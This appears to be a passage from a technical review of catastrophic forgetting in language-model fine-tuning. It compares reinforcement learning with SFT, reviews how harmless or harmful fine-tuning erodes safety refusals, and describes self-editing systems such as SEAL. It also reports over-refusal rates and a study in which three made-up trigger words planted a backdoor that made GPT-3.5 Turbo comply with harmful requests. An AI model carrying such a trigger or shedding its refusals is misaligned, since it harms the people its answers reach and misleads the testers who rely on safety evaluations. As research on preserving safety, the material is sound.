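If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples are close enough to the old model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digit task, where they could calculate which always-correct distribution was closest to the old model's, which they called the oracle.

Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The oracle drops the odd digits and rescales the others, so each even digit gets 0.2 and KL(new‖old) is ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.105. One of the ordinary SFT runs labelled every even digit as 0. Those labels are also always correct, but they move all the probability to a single answer, so the divergence is ln(1/0.18) = 1.71.

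SFT on labels drawn from the oracle preserved more performance on the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. The researchers also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and the two networks showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this task, then, how much a network forgot depended more on the answers it learned to give than on the training algorithm.

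On-policy training moves the model towards something like the oracle without anyone having to calculate the oracle. The model samples its own answers, and the reward selects the correct ones. A correct answer that was twice as likely as another is sampled twice as often, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if the reward is 0 or 1, this selection produces the always-correct distribution closest to the current model, measured by KL(new‖old). They also prove that repeated updates converge to the always-correct model closest to the starting point, but this proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks do not generally meet.

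Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by lowering the probability of wrong answers. To test whether this or the source of the answers explained the difference in forgetting, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. The source of the answers therefore explained the difference.

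*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar explanation at the level of individual tokens. SFT examples contain some tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being confident of a different one. The paper attributes much of the damage to the large gradients from these tokens, which it calls "confident conflicts". Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. A model rarely writes such tokens itself, so on-policy data contains few of them.

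None of this explains why a large shift on new inputs should damage old skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* offers a partial one by measuring how much training degrades the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) behind existing abilities. Reinforcement learning left more of these heads intact than SFT did.

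### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a less regular link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, MMLU exam questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points on these tests with SFT and gained 0.2 with GRPO.

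Their GRPO runs normally included a KL penalty, with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instructions. This may be because a penalty of that strength hardly limits what the model learns, and on-policy sampling already preserves the relative odds of the correct answers. In the idealised objective, the best model multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, that factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a correct answer that the old model gave 1% of the time would become almost certain.

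Across the models, methods and tasks with reported KL divergence, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. Squaring this for comparison with R² shows that a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. The relation does not hold in the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. SFT used correct answers written either by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or by Qwen itself before fine-tuning.

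| New task | Training | KL(old‖new) | Average drop on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT, Qwen's initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | SFT, Llama's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | SFT, Qwen's initial answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | SFT, Llama's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

On each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot less. Divergences also can't be compared across tasks. A divergence of 34.9 on Countdown came with almost no forgetting, while 3.0 on MMLU came with a drop of 14 points. Pooling tasks whose scales differ this much probably lowers the correlation. The estimates are also rough because each uses only 100 examples.

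SFT on Qwen's initial answers caused more forgetting than the explanation in *RL's Razor* predicts. Correct answers sampled from the old model come from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. One possible reason is that a language model trains repeatedly on only a few samples per question (at most five here), so it can learn those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Fresh samples prevent this. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of every pass through the questions, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT.

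The learning rate complicates these comparisons. In the same study, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model no longer reached the same new-task score, even with more passes over the data. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, a low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task when the loss was KL(teacher‖student). At equal learning rates, training on text the student didn't write caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison. Distillation on such text may be gentler than ordinary SFT because the student learns to match whole distributions instead of one answer.

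Chen, Razin and colleagues also simulated the two kinds of training with a simple model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that had to move to a new target. The reinforcement-learning version moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged, while the SFT version took probability from the first. When the researchers put the target further away, the reinforcement-learning version began to forget too.

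### Five new tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning in real models. They argue that earlier studies used tasks that were too familiar, since a model may have seen an old dataset during pretraining and so have little to lose. They chose five visual-reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025: medical images, finding a path through a map, geometry, picture puzzles and financial charts. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in both images and text, on these tasks in that order.

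The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model, measured just after it learned each task and again at the end. Backward transfer is calculated from these averages. GSPO is a later relative of GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Just after learning, 4B | At the end, 4B | Backward transfer, 4B | Backward transfer, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
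| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | −27.8 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | −14.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 | −8.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | −18.5 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | −14.4 |

Every form of reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but the losses were still large. With GRPO, the 4B model ended at 15.3% on the path-finding task, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the SFT models learned to answer directly while the others learned to reason first.

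Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the inputs used to compute the KL penalty. GRPO computes it on the current task, so while the model learns about financial charts, the penalty limits changes only to its answers about charts. In the two-weight network, task B depends on x + y, so a penalty on changes to task B's output treats equal increases in x and y alike. With a penalty strength of 1, training ends at (1.5, 1.5), the same point as averaging in equal shares. A penalty on changes to task A's outputs would lead to the EWC solution, which is far better on both tasks.

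The results only partly fit this account. The KL penalty on the new task reduced forgetting at both model sizes. At 2B, however, the model learned 7 points less than GRPO without the penalty and had a lower final average (42.3%, against 44.3%). At 4B, it learned almost as much, and its final average was 3.7 points higher.

New-task KL divergence can still predict forgetting even if it makes a poor penalty. Among runs that learn the same task, those that change their outputs on it more have probably also changed more of the weights that old tasks use. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task because a large model has too many past tasks to measure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues credit them with a bound that uses old-task prompts, so the bound is closer to Luo and colleagues' position than to the law in *RL's Razor*.

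### A bound on forgetting

Luo and colleagues prove that old-task KL divergence limits forgetting. The fall in average reward on an old task satisfies

loss ≤ B√(HD/2).

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on questions from the old task while each model continues partial answers that the old model wrote. The proof has three steps:

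1. The change in average reward is at most B times the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over whole answers.
3. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, which averages HD.

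With B = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.0002, HD is 0.02 and the loss is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. With D = 0.02, the limit is √1 = 1, which is uninformative because a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. Longer answers need much smaller changes. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, so D would have to be below about 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

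The bound describes the worst case, so a model may lose far less than it allows. It also covers only the average over the questions measured. An average D of 0.0002 could come from a model that is unchanged on 99% of questions and has a D of 0.02 on the other 1%. The bound gives no protection on that 1%, which might include an agent's response to an unexpected false invoice.

### Protecting the weights that moved

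Measuring D requires old questions, which may no longer be available. Luo and colleagues replace it with the Fisher approximation, and then replace the Fisher information with something cheaper, the distance each weight moved during earlier training. A reinforcement-learning update is built from the same derivatives that the Fisher information squares, so weights with high Fisher information tend to move further. The match is exact only if the reward affects all weights in a similar way. Their method, continual policy optimization (CPO), works as follows:

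1. Train on the first task with GSPO.
2. In each weight matrix, mark the weights that moved furthest, which is the top 2.5% in the 4B and 8B models and the top 10% in the 2B model.
3. During the next task, add a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the marked weights since the last task ended.
4. Mark the weights that moved furthest this time as well, keep the old marks, and continue.

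This penalty applies equally to every marked weight, but its form matters a great deal. With squared changes instead of absolute ones, the 4B model's final accuracy was 57.4%, barely above the 55.9% of GSPO alone. Suppose a marked weight starts at 0 and the new task's loss, ½(w − 3)², is lowest at w = 3. With a squared penalty (λ/2)w², training moves the weight to 3/(1 + λ), which is never zero however large λ is, whereas an absolute penalty μ|w| keeps it at exactly 0 once μ reaches 3. Squared penalties therefore allow small movements in many weights, and Luo and colleagues found this pattern in the trained models. They report only one strength for the squared penalty, so a stronger one might have done better.

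The choice of weights also mattered. Marking the same number of weights at random gave 56.2%, barely better than GSPO. With the full method, the 8B model had a backward transfer of −2.2, compared with −17.3 for GSPO. CPO helped the 2B model much less, and its accuracy on the path-finding task still ended at 23.7%.

CPO marks no weights before the first task, so during that task it does not protect what the model learned in pretraining or safety training. After that, it marks only weights that a new task has changed a lot, so it can miss others that the earlier behaviour depends on. Even so, the 4B model's average score on 11 outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3 over the five tasks with CPO, while it fell to 50.9 with GSPO. The CPO model had one large loss, from 68.2 to 49.4 on questions about real-world photographs.

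### One round and several

All three papers find that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. Their explanations differ, but all three conclude that the usual KL penalty on the new task is not the cause. Luo and colleagues say *RL's Razor* partly credits that penalty, but that paper's language-model runs did not use one. On-policy training seems to keep changes small when the model can already produce some good answers, but it does not guarantee small changes when the new task is far from anything the model does.

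The papers disagree about how much forgetting remains, but their experiments differ in several ways at once. *RL Forgets!* tests vision-language models on a series of tasks chosen to be unfamiliar, using only one task order. The other two papers mainly test text models, and each model learns only one new task. However, images and repeated rounds of training do not always cause forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that control robots from images and instructions. These models learned one task after another and forgot little, whereas SFT in the same setting caused heavy forgetting.

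Repeated rounds of training probably account for some of the forgetting that Luo and colleagues found. Under GSPO, the 2B model scored 68.3% on medical images after learning them, then 66.0%, 64.2%, 60.4% and 55.5% after each of the next four tasks. A study that stopped after one further task would have found a loss of about 2 points instead of 13. But the model's path-finding score fell from 68.0% to 47.8% after just one further task, geometry.

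## Safety training as the thing protected

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, so later training can weaken the refusals even when none of the new examples concerns safety. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

### Refusals lost to harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary public instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored 5. Both models' safety declined more on malware, fraud, economic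 harm and political campaigning than in other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly every example in a set like Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so training on the set may teach the model to comply more generally.

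They also mixed refusals into the new data, a simple form of replay. The share of answers scoring 5 fell to 21.8% with 250 refusals, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more than 250 made little difference. The model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) applies the same concern to models that keep learning while people use them. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses requests, many for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less. The results of safety tests run before its release then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it.

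### The design of *Unforgotten Safety*

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety training as the first task in a sequence and a customer's fine-tuning as the second, so they can test whether continual-learning methods preserve refusals. They consider a company that trains customised models for its customers. It controls the training procedure and has its own safety data, but doesn't control what customers upload.

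The experiment began by training LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples from the public WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked suspicious. The model was then fine-tuned with LoRA on one of three tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python coding tasks. The attack success rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as the judge.

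They compared plain fine-tuning with six methods. One was EWC, with the safety-trained weights as the anchor. Another was learning without forgetting (LwF), which PackNet's authors had also used as a comparison. In this version, LwF minimises

L_new + β × average of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

where x ranges over the customer's own inputs. The list of numbers h(x) is the model's internal state in its last layer, just before it computes its output, and h_safe(x) is the same list in the safety-trained model. The penalty keeps the model's processing of mathematics problems close to what it was, in the hope that refusals will survive as well. It uses no harmful requests and no old data.

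A-GEM is a cheaper version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method. It stores some safety examples but doesn't train on them directly. At each step, it computes two gradients, g_new for the customer's data and g_safe for the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, the planned step would raise the loss on the safety examples, so A-GEM replaces g_new with

g_new − [(g_new · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

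Suppose g_new is (2, −1) and g_safe is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the formula changes g_new to (2, 0). The first weight moves as planned, and the second stays fixed because moving it would have damaged safety. This protects only the average loss on the stored examples, and only if the steps are small.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples along with the logits that the safety-trained model gave them. Logits are the raw scores for each possible token before the model converts them to probabilities. DER minimises

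L_new + λ × average over the stored examples of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's logits and z is the stored ones. Suppose an answer can begin with either a refusing token or a complying one, and the old logits were 2.2 and 0. The model then refused with probability 0.9. If new training brings both logits to 0, that probability falls to 0.5 and the penalty is 2.2², or 4.84. DER is slightly stricter than a KL penalty, because raising both logits by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged but still costs 2.

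Of the remaining two methods, Refresh Learning replays stored refusals and adds a short unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it measures the total change from the pretrained model twice, once after safety training and once after the customer's training, and keeps the larger change. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and training on mathematics then lowered it by 0.2, the total changes are 0.3 and 0.1, so MagMax keeps 0.3. It then applies a scaling factor to all the changes it kept.

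### Results with harmless data

| Method | Attack success after mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | Attack success after code (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
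| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

The three methods that store safety examples kept attack success below 1% on both tasks. Sentiment labelling did much less damage than the other task, with attack success at 6.2% after plain fine-tuning. Every other method brought that down to 2.2% or less, although Refresh Learning cut accuracy on the task from 95.4% to 87.3%.

EWC failed to prevent most of the damage to safety training when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics. It protected refusals better when the model was fine-tuned on code, but the model then solved fewer than half as many programming problems as it did with plain fine-tuning. The penalty strength, λ, may have been too low for mathematics and too high for code, so one result per task may understate what EWC can do.

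The smaller differences in task scores are less reliable. The code test has 164 problems, so DER's 18.9% is only three problems below plain fine-tuning's 20.7%. The mathematics test has 500 problems, and each score on it has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points.

LwF's result is surprising because its penalty used no harmful requests. Keeping the model's internal state steady on mathematics problems was apparently enough to preserve most refusals. But LwF also had the lowest mathematics score, so part of its advantage may come from learning less.

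DER and A-GEM needed very little safety data. The store was 5% of the size of the new dataset, or 250 examples for mathematics.

### New examples that contradict the old

Training on the harmless datasets overwrites refusals mostly as a side effect. Learning to solve mathematics problems doesn't require a model to change how it responds to requests for malware, so in principle it can learn the mathematics and still refuse those requests, just as the point (1, 3) suited both tasks in the two-weight example.

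Opposed training trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. No setting of the weights can make the model both refuse and answer the same request, so protecting the old behaviour means learning less of the new data. The result depends on how strongly a method protects the old behaviour.

Alssum and colleagues tested this by replacing part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and compliant answers from another public collection, keeping the total at 5,000 examples.

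| Attack success (%) | No harmful examples | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

When 30% of the customer's data was harmful, it contained 1,500 harmful examples, six times as many as the 250 safety examples in DER's store. DER could still preserve the safety training because training can reuse each stored example many times, and λ sets how strongly each one affects the model.

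LwF collapsed as the share of harmful examples rose from 10% to 20%. It computes its penalty on the customer's inputs, so on each harmful example the ordinary loss pulls the model towards compliance while the penalty pulls it back towards its old state. With enough of these examples, the ordinary loss outweighs the penalty. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier findings that this kind of imitation becomes hard to train when the new data is very unlike what the earlier model learned from.

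The collapse may also start earlier than the table shows. On all three tasks, the paper reports the same attack success rates for LwF with 10% harmful data as with none (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). Separate runs would rarely match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

A-GEM did almost as well as DER on harmless mathematics data, but when 10% of the examples were harmful, its attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 16.6%. This is probably because A-GEM only blocks steps that would raise the loss on its stored examples and doesn't restore refusals that weaken anyway. DER's penalty grows as the model's logits move away from the stored ones, so it keeps correcting the model.

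With 10% harmful examples, cutting DER's store from 250 examples to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Lisa, an existing defence that also uses safety data during fine-tuning, performed about as well as DER, with attack success of 1.8% at 10% harmful data and 7.1% at 30%. DER also reduced attack success after mathematics training on two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

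However, the DER model refused more harmless requests. On three sets of requests that only look dangerous, it refused 14.4% after mathematics training with 10% harmful data, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data made it oversensitive. But they don't report how often the safety-trained model refused such requests before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved an existing tendency to refuse them.

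### Choosing which examples to learn from

A service provider can also protect refusals by leaving out some of the new data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, rank training examples by the length of their gradient:

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i)‖.

An example with a large G_i would move the weights a long way. To test whether such examples do more harm, the researchers drew three training sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000 harmless instructions: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, and a random sample. Qwen-2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the large-gradient set, to 12.7% after the random set, and to 5.8% after the median set.

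Most of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the median group. The model would normally have written more, so each short answer required a large change. The content of these examples was not close to harmful. They resemble the "confident conflicts" that *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* leaves out of the loss, except that Bach and colleagues drop whole examples instead of tokens.

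For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Compute the gradient length for each remaining example.
3. Train on the ones closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

They tested it over four successive rounds: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success averaged over the checkpoints, with three random starts for each method.

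| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Gradient selection | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Gradient selection had the lowest average attack success on all three models without using any safety data. When Bach and colleagues kept every example but capped the gradient length, attack success on Qwen2.5 was still 31.2%, so taking smaller steps was not a substitute for selection. Selection makes training about 50% slower. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead reduced attack success further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

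EWC halved attack success on Qwen2.5 but barely changed it on LLaMA-3.1. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made LLaMA-3.1 less safe. This is true on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests (31.0% with EWC, 27.8% with plain fine-tuning), but not in the results above.

Because these are averages over rounds, they don't show whether safety kept falling or recovered. Task order also made a large difference. Putting medical questions before mathematics lowered LLaMA-3.1's attack success from 18.3% to 1.0% with gradient selection, and from 43.6% to 11.0% with the KL penalty. For the KL model, this reordering helped more than switching to gradient selection in the original order.

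The filter could also let through new data that opposes the old, because a long, fluent harmful answer does not necessarily have an unusually large gradient. Bach and colleagues tested the method only on harmless data.

### Three harmless rounds

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, report attack success after each round. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, science questions and summaries of German news, in all six possible orders. The rates below average their plain fine-tuning results over the six orders.

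| Attack success (%) | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

The first round did most of the damage, so studies with only one round probably capture much of the average loss, but they don't show how one round affects the next. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose only to 10.4% when training on science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. Some later rounds partly restored refusals, but no sequence brought either model back to its starting level. Three rounds of code alone also weakened both models' refusals, so the damage does not depend on switching between tasks.

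Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then compared two uses of replay: training the model on good answers to the stored requests, and keeping its logits close to their earlier values, as DER does. Both used the same 500 stored examples, 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones, and the logits came from the original model in every round. The table gives results after the third round, averaged over three of the orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in OR-Bench-hard, a difficult test set, that the model refused.

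| Training | Mistral: attack success (%) | Mistral: over-refusal (%) | Llama: attack success (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Replayed answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept both models close to their starting behavior, including their faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three-quarters of the harmless ones. This suggests that the over-refusal in *Unforgotten Safety* may have come partly from the safety-trained model. It also means that DER's very low attack success rate in that study depended on starting from a model that already reliably refused harmful requests.

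Replaying answers changed Mistral much more. It removed nearly all compliance with harmful requests, but the model then refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so they didn't show this difference.

### What the refusal tests leave out

The Oxford Martin post suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusal as a model learns, instead of relying only on its answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried a simple version. They averaged a model's internal activations on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and measured how far this "refusal direction" turned during training. A similarity of 1 means it did not turn. On Mistral, similarity to the original direction was 0.74 after plain fine-tuning and 0.72 after replaying answers, although attack success was 69.6% after plain fine-tuning and 1.0% after replay.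 With DER, the similarity was 0.98. The measure reflected how much the model had changed, but not whether it had become safer.

Testing a model's answers can also give a misleading picture of its safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that ended in three made-up words, paired with compliant answers. On their usual test, 4.2% of the model's answers got the highest harmfulness score. When they added the three words to the test requests, the share was 63.3%.

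Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models in these experiments had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the oldest date from 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* followed safety training with only one further round, and the longest sequence in the other studies was four rounds. Automated judges scored nearly all the answers. Bach and colleagues also measured truthfulness, but the other experiments tested only refusals and task skills. None of the experiments gave a model a job where it might come across something harmful that nobody had asked about, such as the false invoice.

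## Systems that revise themselves over repeated rounds

In the safety experiments, people picked the new training data and decided when each round began. A system that revises itself makes some of these choices, so a change in one version can affect how it produces the next. Some systems revise their weights, and others revise the instructions and code around a model whose weights stay fixed.

### A model that writes its own training notes

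*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system of the first kind built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In SEAL, a model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", a set of training notes that can also include settings such as the learning rate. Training on the self-edit then changes the model's weights.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned facts from short passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. An inner loop applies one self-edit:

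1. Show the model a passage and ask it to list the passage's implications.
2. Train a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. Ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and record its accuracy.

An outer loop taught the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers ran the inner loop three times on every self-edit and, for each passage, kept the one with the best average accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model to write the 50 winners, starting from its weights before any inner-loop updates. A round took 750 inner loops, or about six hours on two H100 processors.

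The best notes for one version of the model may not be the best for the next, because their score depends on the weights they update. SEAL therefore collects new self-edits from the current model in every round. The table shows accuracy after two rounds of the outer loop.

| Training text | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
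| Passage and the original model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL barely outperforms GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on single passages, but its lead is clearer on 200 passages together. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which settings to train with. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

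In SEAL, people supplied the passages, the questions that defined success, and the training algorithm. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. Such a procedure could be arbitrary code that collects data or rewrites the software around the model, but both that study and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings.

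### What successive self-edits erase

The main SEAL results test each update in isolation. To test how updates accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages, had it train on a new self-edit for each, and retested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Over eight self-edits, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. SEAL's reward counted only the new passage, so a self-edit that erased the previous passage could score as well as one that erased nothing.

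One remedy is to test each update before accepting it. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds such a check to SEAL. Each self-edit produces a LoRA adapter, and the check measures how much the adapter would damage the model's answers to questions about earlier passages. If the damage exceeds a set limit, the method scales the adapter down just enough to meet the limit. If the adapter still does too much damage when scaled to a small fraction of its original strength, the method rejects it.

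Hoy and Celik tried three measures of damage on Qwen2.5-7B, over sequences of eight self-edits. They allowed a 7% fall in accuracy, a loss of confidence of 0.08 bits per token, or a KL divergence of 0.7 bits per token. The accuracy limit gave the largest total gain, although the model's outputs moved about equally far under all three. Their main results compare the limits with one another, so those results don't show how much forgetting the check prevented. The divergence kept accumulating over the eight edits.

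Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, instead put forgetting into the reward. Their method, SCoL, has the model choose which of its layers to update, up to 10 out of 28, and trains LoRA adapters on those layers alone. The reward for an update after passage t is

accuracy on passage t − λ × average over earlier passages s of (b_s − current accuracy on s),

where b_s is the accuracy on passage s just after the model learned it. Suppose one choice of layers gives 60% accuracy on the new passage but leaves earlier passages 20 points below their baselines on average. With λ = 1, its reward is 0.40. Another choice gives 50% accuracy and leaves the earlier passages only 5 points below, so it wins with 0.45. Because b_s never changes, a loss of 2 points per update costs 20 points after ten updates. A comparison with only the previous version would count 2 points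 each time.

During training, the model proposed 10 choices of layers for each passage in a stream of 50, and the procedure kept the update with the highest reward before moving on. The researchers then used the rankings to train the model as it was before the stream, so it learned to choose layers better without keeping the facts from the passages. They repeated this once, then tested the model on 100 new passages, where it made one choice for each, with no check for forgetting. All the methods that trained on the passages used the same notes, which a frozen SEAL model had written in advance.

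| Method | Accuracy just after each update (%) | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.17 | 28.17 |
| SEAL | 13.70 | 1.30 |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.30 | 14.64 |
| Always the last 10 layers | 28.78 | 20.10 |
| SCoL | 35.40 | 20.46 |

After 100 updates with SEAL, the model had lost nearly all of its ability to answer these questions. The forgetting term helped substantially, but the model still knew less about the passages than it had before reading any of them. Always updating the last 10 layers retained almost as much as SCoL did. The model's own choices mainly helped it learn each new passage, and most of the protection came from leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

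The layers SCoL chose matched those with the highest Fisher information for the new passage 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.7% for random choices. EWC instead uses the Fisher information of the old data to decide which weights to protect. A layer could be very important to both the new passage and the old ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test how often that happened.

SCoL was also tested on documents that arrived in segments, with no questions until the end. Here the reward measured how well the model predicted each segment and how much worse it became at predicting earlier ones. On 20 long documents, SCoL answered 37.0% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on one segment after another reached 23.0%, below the 29.5% of a model that had never seen the documents. Because the reward did not need labelled examples, it would be useful for an agent learning from its own experience,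 but it treated every earlier sentence as equally worth keeping.

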